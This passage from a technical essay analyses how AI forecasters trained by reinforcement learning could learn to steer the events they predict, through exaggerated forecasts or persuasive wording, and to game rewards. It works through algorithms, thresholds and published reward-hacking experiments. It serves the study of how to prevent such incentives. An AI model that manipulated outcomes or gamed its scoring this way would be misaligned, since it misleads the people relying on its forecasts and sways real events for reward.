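| 1 | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

A learner that holds the outcome fixed follows the slope in the second column and stops at a report of 0.6, while one that follows the total slope keeps raising its report until it reaches 1.

Forecasters that write out their reasoning usually learn by policy gradient. Turtel and colleagues state that their method assigns credit through sampled reasoning rather than by differentiating the likelihood directly, and they apply the update to every token of each rollout. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues apply theirs to all the text the agent generates, including its tool calls. If an agent sent an email that helped its forecast come true, the update would make the agent more likely to send such an email, as well as to give that forecast.

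Even a policy gradient holds the outcome fixed if the developer scores the sampled outputs against stored outcomes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation in earlier methods for environments that respond to the policy. Those methods reach stable policies rather than optimal ones.

A search over training settings can bring back the incentive to steer, just as the choice of checkpoint can. Treutlein and Hudson point out that if the developer judges the settings by total score, the search would favour those that produce steering.

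### Three ways to steer

Whether steering survives the rest of training depends on how much the same habit lowers reward on questions without a lever. One example uses questions on which an honest forecast is 0.6. Like the other examples in this part, it assumes that each rollout has its own outcome and that the rollout's output reaches the people who can affect the event.

| Behaviour | Gain with a lever | Cost without one | Lever rate needed |
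|---|---|---|---|
| Report 0.8 on every question | 0.02 | 0.04 | Above two-thirds |
| Report 0.8 only where there is a lever | 0.02 | 0 | Any above zero |
| Use persuasive wording everywhere but still report 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 | Any above zero |

#### Exaggerating everywhere

A model that cannot tell the questions it can influence from ordinary ones gains 0.02 by steering on a share λ of questions and loses 0.04 on the rest. Steering yields a net gain only if 0.02λ exceeds 0.04(1 − λ), which requires λ to be above 0.04/0.06, or two-thirds. At any lower share, training on the ordinary questions removes the habit. None of the live designs estimated earlier came near two-thirds, though a chatbot predicting replies to its own messages would exceed it.

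The threshold applies to an exaggeration of twenty percentage points. A smaller exaggeration gives a net gain at a lower lever rate, because the loss on ordinary questions shrinks with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from the lever shrinks only in proportion to it. The best blanket exaggeration is 0.05λ/(1 − λ), which is about half a percentage point at λ = 10% and 0.005 of a point at λ = 0.1%. Rare levers therefore bias a forecaster that doesn't distinguish lever questions from ordinary ones, but by too little for anyone to notice.

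#### Exaggerating only where there is a lever

A model that reports 0.8 only when it recognises a lever loses nothing on the other questions. Its average gain over all questions is 0.02λ, which is positive however small λ is, so rarer levers slow the learning of this behaviour but don't remove the incentive for it.

However, the model has to recognise levers accurately. It loses 0.04 on each false alarm, so more than two-thirds of the questions it treats as having a lever must really have one. If λ is 0.1% and the model recognises every lever, it can wrongly see a lever in no more than about one in 2,000 ordinary questions. That is easy if the prompt states that backers will see the forecast, but it may be impossible if the model has to guess who reads its output.

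#### Persuasive wording

Suppose the model's explanation persuades enough backers to raise the campaign's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, while its forecast stays at 0.6. The forecast is 0.3 too low, but the event is more predictable, and the expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.18. If nobody reads the explanation, the loss stays at 0.24, so the model can use the same wording on every question without having to recognise when it has a lever.

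There is no threshold only if the persuasive wording doesn't reduce the reward in some other way. With λ at 0.1%, the wording's average gain is only 0.00006 per question. A length penalty of that size would cancel the gain, and so would a tiny loss of accuracy from using the explanation to persuade instead of analyze. Wording in a separate summary for readers is less likely to reduce the reward than wording in the reasoning that produces the forecast.

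If the report also rises to 0.9 when the wording influences the outcome, the expected loss falls by 0.15 to 0.09. But reporting 0.9 adds 0.09 to the expected loss when nobody receives the output, so the model again needs to detect when it has a lever.

### How many samples outweigh the noise

A positive average gain may not show up in a small number of samples. In the crowdfunding example, an honest report of 0.6 loses 0.16 if the campaign succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, while a report of 0.8 loses 0.04 or 0.64. For either report, the gap between the two losses is at least ten times the average gain of 0.02.

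A rough test is how many independent samples of each behaviour it takes for the gain to equal two standard errors:

samples of each = 4 × (variance of honest loss + variance of steering loss) / gain²

For a report of 0.8, this gives 4 × (0.0096 + 0.0756) / 0.0004, or about 850 samples. If the model instead raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9 and reports 0.9, the gain is 0.15 and about 12 are enough.

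The last column of this table shows the total number of scored rollouts when λ is 0.1%, the model attempts to steer in 1% of the rollouts that have a lever, and every attempt reaches its audience and works.

| Steering behaviour | Gain | Steering samples | Scored rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best report when the event moves a tenth of the way to the forecast | 0.000125 | 5.6 million | 560 billion |
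| Report 0.8 on the crowdfunding lever | 0.02 | 850 | 85 million |
| Report 1 on the crowdfunding lever | 0.04 | 420 | 42 million |
| Raise the chance to 0.9 by wording, still report 0.6 | 0.06 | 15 | 1.5 million |
| Raise the chance to 0.9 and report 0.9 | 0.15 | 12 | 1.2 million |

At the pace of Han and colleagues' system, 85 million scored rollouts would take about 180 years, and 1.2 million would take about two and a half years. OpenForecaster's training run used more than 1.2 million rollouts, though on resolved questions.

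The strength of a lever therefore matters more than its frequency. Making levers ten times as common cuts the number of rollouts needed by a factor of ten, while raising the gain from 0.02 to 0.15 cuts it by a factor of about seventy. A developer may do more good by removing the few strongest levers than by removing many weak ones.

Gradient updates happen whether or not a difference is statistically significant, so 850 is not a hard limit. With 85 samples of each behaviour, a report of 0.8 would still look better than the honest one about three times in four. With fewer samples, chance has more influence on the direction of the updates, and two runs with the same settings may end differently. The test also leaves out noise from other rollouts. With these values, about one rollout in 100,000 is a steering sample, and updates from all the others change many of the same weights.

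### How long take-off takes

The simplest model of the learning process has two options, honest and steering, on questions where the model recognises a lever. Let π be the probability of steering, g the gain, and η the learning rate. The learner adjusts the log-odds of steering, log(π/(1 − π)), which is how a softmax policy with two options works. Updates happen on all questions, but only the share λ with a lever affect this choice. The average change per update is

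change in log-odds = ηλg × π(1 − π)

A given change in log-odds alters π by π(1 − π) times as much, so

change in π = ηλg × π²(1 − π)²

The square of π slows the start. A rarely tried option produces few samples, and each of them moves a small probability only slightly. While π is small, 1/π falls by about ηλg per update, so the time before steering takes off is roughly

take-off time ≈ 1 / (η × λ × g × starting value of π)

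*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) uses a learning rate of 0.1 in a toy model with three actions. With that rate, one rollout per update, λ = 0.1%, g = 0.02 and a starting probability of 1%, the approximation gives 50 million updates. The exact solution takes 54 million updates to reach a steering probability of 50%, and nearly half of them are needed to get from 1% to 2%. If g is 0.15, the total falls to about 7 million. The learning rate in a real training run isn't comparable because it acts on billions of weights, so the ratios matter more than the totals.

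The equations also give the number of successes the learner needs. While steering is rare, each rewarded steering sample raises the log-odds of steering by about ηg on average. Raising the probability of steering from 1% to 50% takes about 5.6/(ηg) successes, or 2,800 for a gain of 0.02 and 370 for a gain of 0.15. The lever rate λ cancels out, so if it is ten times lower, the learner needs ten times as many rollouts but the same number of successes. If the starting probability is ten times lower, the learner needs only about 40% more successes, though collecting them takes over nine times as long.

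In training experiments, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) likewise finds that the expected number of successful groups predicts take-off better than the number of attempts does. Half of all runs took off at about 35 expected successful groups.

A learner trained with GRPO can't start to reinforce steering until one group of rollouts contains both a success and a failure. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in a model with two responses, the policy stays unchanged until then. With eight rollouts per question and a 1% chance of steering in each, about 8% of groups on questions with a lever would contain both. The learner would see its first such group after about 13 of those questions on average. If 0.1% of all questions have a lever (λ = 0.1%), the first update that could favour steering would come after about 13,000 questions, or just over 100,000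 rollouts.

A learner can take much longer to learn steering when it can also improve by forecasting honestly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a learner with three actions that initially chooses the worst one 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

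For a forecaster, the second-best action after steering could be a more careful honest forecast. The model samples it often, so training reinforces it early. As honest forecasts improve, the average reward rises and steering beats that average by less. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that progress can be exponentially slow when a policy almost always chooses a suboptimal action, and that early updates can make the best action less likely.

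A learner that is slow to pick up steering may still learn it later, though. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* finds that training tends to overlook good actions with low starting probabilities, but that longer training may reach them once the likelier ones have converged. So if a model isn't steering halfway through a run, that is only weak evidence that it won't be by the end.

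### What a group baseline removes

The calculations so far give each rollout its own outcome, but on a live question all the rollouts in a group share one. This changes the result, because a rollout that influences the event also changes the scores of the rollouts it is compared with.

Ye and colleagues prove that, without a lever, subtracting the group's mean reward as a baseline only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K for a group of K rollouts. Their proof assumes that the reports don't affect the outcome. A lever breaks that assumption, and part of a rollout's own effect ends up in the baseline.

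*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for rewards that depend on the whole group, such as bonuses for varied answers. It proves that GRPO weights a rollout's effect on the other rollouts' rewards by −1/(K − 1), whereas the true gradient would weight it by +1. If a rollout raises every rollout's reward equally, the negative terms exactly cancel the gain in its own reward.

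The Brier score shows what survives the cancellation. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, pᵢ the report of rollout i, and p̄ the group's mean report. Subtracting the mean reward gives

advantage of rollout i = (mean of p² − pᵢ²) + 2Y(pᵢ − p̄)

The outcome affects a rollout's advantage only in proportion to how far its report pᵢ differs from the group's mean p̄. Wording that raises the chance of the event by Δ changes the rollout's expected advantage by 2Δ(pᵢ − p̄), which is zero if the report equals the mean and negative if it is lower.

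#### Steering by wording

Suppose four rollouts all report 0.6, and the developer publishes one whose wording raises the event's chance from 0.6 to 0.9. Every rollout's expected loss falls equally, from 0.24 to 0.18, so all four advantages are zero. The group baseline therefore removes the reward for steering through wording, which had seemed to need no minimum lever rate.

If the published rollout also reports 0.9, its expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the other three. The wording and the new number together improved its score by 0.15, but its lead is now only 0.09 because the other three each improved by 0.06.

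A model that chose its wording and its number independently would gain nothing on average from persuasive wording, because reports above the mean would balance those below it. The persuasive text and the matching number therefore have to occur in the same rollout. If 1% of rollouts are persuasive and 5% of those also report 0.9, only 0.05% of rollouts have both, so s is 0.05% instead of 1%.

When the developer publishes one of the honest rollouts instead of the steering attempt, the chance stays at 0.6 and a report of 0.9 scores 0.09 below the others. If each of four rollouts is equally likely to be published, the combination loses 0.045 on average, and training discourages it. Training reinforces it only if the developer publishes more than half of such attempts. A developer who always published the best-argued forecast might well publish that many.

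#### Steering by the number alone

The group baseline discourages exaggerated forecasts even more. Suppose the published forecast is 0.8 and the other three are 0.6. The campaign's chance rises to 0.7, halfway between the two forecasts, and all four rollouts have an expected loss of 0.22, so the exaggeration earns no relative reward even when it is published. When one of the 0.6 forecasts is published instead, the exaggerated forecast's expected loss is 0.04 higher than the others'. If a fund trades on the average of the four forecasts, the chance rises only to 0.625 and the exaggerated forecast's expected loss is 0.03 higher.

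The same holds for small changes. If the group's common report is h, a rollout that reports slightly more, h + δ, gains about 2(f(h) − h)δ relative to the others. This gain is zero only if f(h) = h, so the group can settle only at a fixed point. For the reported number, a policy gradient with a group baseline and a shared outcome behaves much like a gradient that holds the outcome fixed.

#### When the protection disappears

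The protection comes from rollouts sharing an outcome, and in many deployed systems they don't. A hospital makes one forecast for each patient, so a developer who trains on the results has no other rollouts for that patient to compare it with. PPO, another common policy-gradient algorithm, subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group mean. That estimate doesn't change with the outcome of the individual case, so steering keeps its full gain of 0.15.

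Team-GRPO, a change proposed for an unrelated reason, could have the same effect. Gao and colleagues propose it because standard GRPO makes models less varied. It gives each rollout credit for its effect on the whole group. In the example with four reports of 0.6, Team-GRPO would credit the published wording with the improvement in all four scores, 0.24 in total. It suits the tasks they tested, where answers don't affect outside events, but on live questions with levers it would restore the incentive that the group baseline had removed.

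### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model's outputs become too unlike those of the model it started from. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that balances reward against this penalty:

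final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A behaviour with an advantage of g has its odds multiplied by exp(g/β).

Ye and colleagues set β to zero in AlphaBet, so nothing penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They used 0.005 when they reproduced OpenForecaster's training. With β at 0.005, a steering behaviour that starts with a probability of 1% would rise to about 36% if its gain were 0.02, and would become almost certain if its gain were 0.15. With β at 0.05, it would rise only to 1.5% with the smaller gain and about 17% with the larger one.

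Rare behaviours need larger gains to overcome the penalty. For a behaviour to reach a probability of 50%, its gain must be about β × log(1/starting probability). With β at 0.005, the required gain is about 0.023 for a behaviour that starts at 1% and 0.069 for one that starts at one in a million.

These figures don't include the lever rate because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the model can recognise a lever from the prompt, making levers rarer delays the result without changing it. If it can't, the relevant gain is the average over all the questions that look alike. For the persuasive wording, that average is 0.00006 when λ is 0.1%, and with β at 0.005 the odds of using the wording rise by only about 1%. A drift penalty can therefore stop a model that uses the same wording everywhere, even if it would hardly restrain one that recognises levers.

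### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) plots the scaling factor for right-or-wrong rewards, 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. The factor is about 10 when p is 1% and 2 when p is 50%.

With probability forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the penalty for exaggerating. Suppose there is no lever, the true chance is 0.6, and half the rollouts in a group report 0.6 while the other half report 0.8. The higher reports score 0.12 better than the lower ones if the event happens and 0.28 worse if it doesn't. Subtracting only the mean gives the higher reports an average advantage of −0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes their advantage +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't.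 Their average advantage is then +0.2, so training reinforces them.

The two-thirds threshold therefore disappears, and exaggeration spreads even when λ is zero. A lever strengthens this effect. If publishing 0.8 raises the true chance to 0.7, the average advantage of the higher reports doubles to +0.4, whereas it would be zero with mean subtraction alone.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this distortion in experiments where the forecaster had no lever on the outcome. They trained simple forecasters on simulated yes-or-no events in 20 categories. With the division, forecasts went to 1%, the lowest available value, for categories with a true chance below half, and to 99%, the highest, for those above half. Stated probabilities differed from actual ones by an average of 24 percentage points with the division and 0.2 points without it. A language model predicting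 the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with average gaps of 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. PPO, which does not divide by the group's spread, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

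## When a value-based learner comes to prefer steering

A value-based learner, which usually picks the output with the highest estimated score, corrects the estimate for an output each time it tries it:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (score − old estimate)

If the step size is 1/n on the nth try, the estimate is the plain average of all the scores so far. A constant step size gives recent scores more weight.

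This rule doesn't depend on why an output scored well, so if a forecast helps bring about the event, the estimate for that forecast includes the effect of that help. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a learner trained this way on randomly sampled predictions ends up with its highest estimate on the performative optimum, which is a report of 1 in the crowdfunding example. This holds only in the long run, and only if the learner tries every report often enough in episodes that contain the lever.

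Few language-model forecasters learn this way. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), current reinforcement learning for language models overwhelmingly uses policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO. PPO also learns to estimate reward, but it uses the estimate as a baseline and not to choose outputs. Value-based learning is better suited to systems that choose from a few options, such as risk levels or page layouts.

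### What the estimate averages over

Suppose the learner can report 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the honest report is 0.6. As before, each forecast has its own outcome and reaches the people who can affect that outcome. The table shows the average scores, which are negative Brier losses.

| Report | With the lever | Without it | Average when λ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
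| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.27994 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.3998 |

If nothing in the input distinguishes the lever episodes, the learner has one estimate for each report, which approaches the value in the last column. The lever improves the estimate for 0.8 by only 0.00006, and the estimate for the honest report remains much better unless λ exceeds the same two-thirds threshold that applies to a policy gradient. More training makes the learner less likely to reverse this ranking.

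If the input does mark the lever, for instance by stating that backers will see the forecast, the learner can keep separate estimates for those episodes. However rare the lever is, these estimates approach the values in the second column, where 0.8 is higher than 0.6 and 1 is higher than both.

A neural network falls somewhere in between. The same weights produce its estimates for marked and unmarked questions, so its estimate for reporting 0.8 in a lever episode is likely to start near −0.28, the value it has learned from ordinary questions. That estimate has to rise by 0.04 just to match the estimate for the honest report.

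### How often the learner tries steering

A common rule for choosing outputs is called ε-greedy. As Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, the learner picks the option with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu. With A options, it therefore tries each of the less favoured ones at a fixed rate of ε/A. Over N forecasts, the expected number of tries of one steering option in lever episodes is

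N × λ × ε/A

With a million forecasts, λ = 0.1%, ε = 10% and ten options, the ε-greedy learner would try the 0.8 report ten times in episodes where it could work. A policy-gradient learner that attempts to steer in 1% of lever episodes would try equally often. But losses on ordinary questions can make the policy-gradient learner attempt steering less often everywhere, while the ε-greedy learner keeps trying at 1%.

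This floor is useful only when there are few options. If the options were 10,000 explanations, the expected number of tries would fall from ten to 0.01. With free text the options are practically endless, and a random choice would be gibberish. Many developers also reduce ε during training. If it falls steadily from 10% to zero over the run, the expected number of tries drops from ten to five.

The learner's starting estimates can matter more than ε. The negative Brier score is never above zero, so a learner that starts every estimate at zero values each untried report as if it would earn a perfect score. It will therefore try every available report in lever episodes, even with no random exploration. If the developer rewards one minus the Brier score instead, zero is the lowest possible reward. The first report that earns more than zero then has the highest estimate, and the learner tries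 the others only at random. Adding a constant to the reward can therefore determine whether a value-based learner discovers steering early, although it makes no difference to a policy gradient with a baseline.

### A sudden switch

Under a policy gradient, steering spreads gradually. An ε-greedy learner switches when one estimate overtakes another. Before that, it reports 0.8 in 1% of marked lever episodes, and afterwards in 91%. The size of the gain affects how long the learner takes to rank the options correctly, but has no effect on how often it steers once it has. A lead of 0.0001 produces the same 91% as a lead of 0.15. (Some value-based learners choose in proportion to a smooth function of the estimates, and they change more gradually.)

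*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports a consequence of this in value-based agents trained on tasks with faulty rewards. In one task the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives five points each time the agent steps on it, and the agent learns to trigger the tile while the box goes down. A safeguard that compared the agent's policy before and after each update did not reliably stop this. The policy changed only once the agent's estimate for the new behaviour was higher, so the estimates used to judge the change already favoured it.

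A check that trains two copies of the agent for many updates, one with the new sample and one without, worked better. It rejects the sample if training on it leads to behaviour that is worse according to the agent's current value estimates. The check requires some initial data with no exploits. For a forecaster, this means that its value estimates may show a coming switch to steering before its forecasts do.

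### Why early luck matters

Suppose the learner uses plain averages and already has an accurate estimate of the honest report's score, −0.24. The first time it reports 0.8 in a lever episode, the campaign has a 70% chance of success. If it succeeds, the report scores −0.04, far above its true average of −0.22. The learner then prefers 0.8 and uses it in nearly every lever episode, so its estimate for 0.8 quickly approaches the true average.

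If the campaign fails, the score is −0.64 and the learner goes back to 0.6. It then retries 0.8 only once in every hundred lever episodes, or once in every 100,000 forecasts when λ is 0.1%. It needs at least three successes to bring the average score for 0.8 above −0.24, which takes about 300,000 forecasts even if every retry succeeds.

The learner corrects an overestimate by using the option, but an underestimate can last because it rarely tries that option again. This works against steering when the gain is small. Even after a lucky start, a couple of failures can push the average for the 0.8 report below −0.24 and send the learner back to waiting. Ignoring the other options, only about 14% of learners would take up the 0.8 report on the first try and never drop it. If the menu included an option that combined a report of 0.9 with wording that raised the chance of success to 0.9, about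 70% would take up that option and keep it.

A learner may also exaggerate its forecasts for a while through luck, even if it has no lever on the outcome. On ordinary questions, a report of 0.8 scores −0.04 whenever the event happens, so a lucky run can lead the learner to favour that report. A short spell of exaggerated forecasts is therefore poor evidence of steering.

### How large the steps can be

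With a constant step size, an estimate never settles completely, because each new score moves it. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate eventually varies around its true value with a standard deviation of

σ × √(step size / (2 − step size))

For a report of 0.8 in a lever episode, σ is 0.275 and the gain is 0.02. To keep the variation below half the gain, the step size can be at most about 0.0026. At a step size of 0.1, a learner that regularly tried both reports would rank the honest one higher nearly 40% of the time.

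But learning is slower with small steps. A neural network whose estimate for the 0.8 report starts at −0.28 would need about 415 tries in lever episodes to reach −0.24 at a step size of 0.0026. At ten tries per million forecasts, that would take more than 40 million forecasts. For the option with a gain of 0.15, the step size can be nearly 0.2, and the option would overtake the honest report after about three tries.

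### Replaying surprising samples

Value-based learners often learn more from a rare success by storing it and reusing it. DQN, a value-based system that learned to play Atari games, kept its latest million samples and used each about eight times. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) changed DQN to replay surprising samples more often, measuring surprise as the gap between the score and the estimate.

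"Prioritized Experience Replay" illustrates the benefit with a task that rewards the agent only if it chooses correctly at all n steps, so random play succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts. With a single success stored among many failures, prioritised replay learned the task in far fewer updates than uniform replay, by several orders of magnitude in the larger tests.

For a forecaster the advantage is smaller, because honest forecasts also produce surprises. The result of an honest report of 0.6 typically differs from the learner's estimate by about 0.1. If the learner's first try of 0.8 failed, the result of a later success would differ from the estimate by 0.6. In one of the settings that Schaul and colleagues recommend, the chance of replay grows with the 0.6th power of this error. The learner would then use the success about three times as often as an ordinary sample, or 24 times instead of eight.

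Those 24 updates still contain only one outcome. In the n-step task, one success proves that the route works, because the reward is certain. A successful campaign proves much less, since it might have succeeded anyway. With replay, an estimate can move after fewer new forecasts, but it takes just as many independent outcomes to show that steering increases reward.

Prioritised replay can even keep a learner from finding a weak lever. The failures of a 0.8 report are more surprising than its successes, so the learner replays them more. Without correction, the estimates in lever episodes would settle at about −0.262 for 0.8 and −0.247 for 0.6, which reverses their true order. Schaul and colleagues correct this bias by giving frequently replayed samples less weight, but the correction is complete only at the end of training. The option with a gain of 0.15 would stay ahead throughout training.

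Developers have begun to add replay to policy-gradient training. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store individual rollouts, reuse those with the largest advantages, and delete them after a set number of training steps, because a language model changes too quickly for old samples to stay useful. They test the method on mathematics problems, where a correct answer is always correct, but a forecaster trained this way would also replay guesses that were right only by luck.

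### Krueger and colleagues' tests

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on whether ordinary learners exploit their influence. It introduces two very simple environments, which it calls unit tests, where a learner can give up some reward now to make the next step easier. The learner is meant to ignore that opportunity.

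In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, and so fully predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the current step.

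In the second test the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Because Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current round's reward, the learners should defect.

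Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test by keeping its predictions honest, and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, passed the second by learning to defect.

Q-learning, the standard value-based method, sometimes failed the second test. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the larger set of 30 runs in their appendix, it failed ten times. These failures occurred only when the learner started with one invented memory of defecting after a defection and its first round followed cooperation. Otherwise it always ended up defecting. The failures were persistent, and some lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

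#### Correlation without credit

The Q-learner cooperated because its moves were correlated from one round to the next. It gave no weight to future rewards, so it never credited cooperation with the reward it brought in the next round.

The learner explored 10% of the time by choosing between the two moves at random, so it made its preferred move 95% of the time. While it preferred cooperating, nearly every cooperation followed another one, and the estimate for cooperating approached −0.05. Its rare defections averaged 0.45, so defecting soon looked better and the learner switched. Nearly every defection then followed another, which pushed the estimate for defecting down towards −0.45. The estimate for cooperating hardly moved, because the learner now rarely cooperated. Once the estimate for defecting fell below it, the learner switched back.

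In the failed runs, the estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. If the previous move had been a coin toss, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would have had no reason to cooperate. Repeated cooperation could not correct the estimate for cooperating, as it would correct a lucky guess, because it made the estimate accurate.

A forecaster could fall into a similar pattern if one forecast changed the conditions for the next, for example because it forecast the same market every day for the same traders. It would need to have a lever in several episodes in a row. If λ is 0.1% and levers are spread at random, only one pair of consecutive episodes in a million has a lever in both.

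The crowdfunding lever works differently because it raises the score of the same forecast that used it. Both a value-based learner and REINFORCE can correctly credit the lever for that increase. Passing the prisoner's dilemma test is therefore no evidence that a learner will ignore a lever that raises its score within the episode. The tests also don't cover rare opportunities to use a lever, since the learner could influence the next step in every round.

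#### Population-based training and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, an outer layer of selection that trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, even though each learner was still updated by the same method.

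One reason is that selection can reward results over a longer period than a single update does. Krueger and colleagues found that REINFORCE as the outer layer produced cooperation when they rewarded it for the total over several steps, but not over only one. Population-based training produced cooperation even at intervals of one step. They attribute this to correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and so has a better score when selection happens. A company that chose between deployed forecasters by their latest scores could similarly favour one whose past forecasts had made its customers more predictable.

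Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it and gains nothing itself. Swapping brought failures close to the level of plain learners in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% at times with ten learners and one-step intervals. No Q-learning run with swapping ended up mostly cooperating.

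Swapping did not help in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and made them more or less likely to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster in this simulation, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the simulation became different from one another, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another. Real forecasters would have the same problem if a developer rotated them between hospitals or regions. Rotation also would not discourage a learner from using a lever that works within an episode, because the learner receives its score before it moves.

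### Later results

Economists have since found the same pattern in pricing and bidding algorithms. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides whether to put money into a shared pool. The learners drifted in and out of cooperation because of the same outdated estimates. In their mathematical model with identical starting estimates, cooperation disappears once exploration exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about 67% if the pool multiplies contributions by 1.8 and about 10% if it multiplies them by 1.1. Cooperation also disappears if the learner updates the estimates for all its options at the same speed, including those it rarely uses.

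Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, explain why such learners keep switching. They study settings where rewards depend on the learner's overall policy as well as its current action, as when drivers cut in front of self-driving cars they know are timid. They prove that a value-based learner whose exploration fades can settle only on a policy in which every action it takes is the best available, given that policy. Always cooperating fails this condition, because a single defection would earn more. In some environments the learner can't settle on any policy.

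These results come from small tables of estimates, and it is uncertain how far they apply to language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes fine-tuning a language model on the prisoner's dilemma test while rewarding only the current round, but reports no results. If a model did cooperate, the cause might be hard to identify, because the model could be imitating cooperative players in its training text, or it might recognise the test from the 2020 paper, which is probably in that text too.

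## What experiments with rare exploitable episodes show

No published experiment appears to vary how often a forecaster has a lever, for instance by training copies of one model with levers in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of their episodes. The closest is a toy experiment in which the lever is either always present or always absent. Studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, give better evidence about rare opportunities, although they don't involve predicting real events.

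### A forecaster whose lever is always on

In Hudson's experiment, a small neural network predicts the results of each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker tends to choose the action with the best predicted results. Only the prediction for the chosen action is scored, so the network can improve its score by making actions with hard-to-predict results look worse than they are.

Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the network predicts both rates accurately, the decision-maker takes the better action and the average log score is −0.69. If the network predicts only a 20% chance of success for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, which is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

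Hudson trained the network with a gradient that ran through the decision-maker's choice. The network's predictions across all eight actions became more accurate at first, then much less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Pretraining the network on historical data made no major difference. Removing the part of the gradient that ran through the choice reduced manipulation.

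A forecaster can therefore learn to steer the outcome when every episode has a lever and the update measures the lever's effect directly. But this network didn't have to discover steering through chance successes, so the experiment can't show how many successes a learner needs.

### How many successes came before take-off

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, counted successful uses of a lever on the grade. They used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems, and another language model judged its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

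The share of problems on which the judge accepts such a string works like a lever rate, and the share of answers in which the model produces it is the starting rate. The expected number of rewarded samples per update is the product of these two rates multiplied by 256, the number of answers in each update.

On its own, the model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, replacing some of them with the strings. Each of 14 kinds of string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran 36 training runs of 300 updates each, including three runs without seeded strings.

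A string counted as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by five percentage points. In all 12 runs where this happened, the first string to be exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewarded samples per update. The string that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of them.

By the time a string's frequency rose sharply, the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples of it. Doubling the starting rate of rewarded samples roughly halved the time before the rise. This agrees with the earlier two-option calculation, in which rarer levers take longer to learn but require the same number of successes. The calculated figure of 370 successes for a gain of 0.15 also falls within the measured range, but this is partly luck, because the calculation used an arbitrary learning rate and an endpoint of 50%.

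At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, the model would have needed over two million answers to collect 234 rewarded samples, even if the judge had accepted every one. The three unseeded runs, with 76,800 answers each, showed no exploitation.

If a forecaster needed as many successes, their rarity would protect some designs almost completely. The live run with published forecasts yields about 0.02 rewarded steering samples every eight days, so it would take roughly 250 years to reach 234. The company that scored two million hospital forecasts could expect 800 such samples, near the top of the range.

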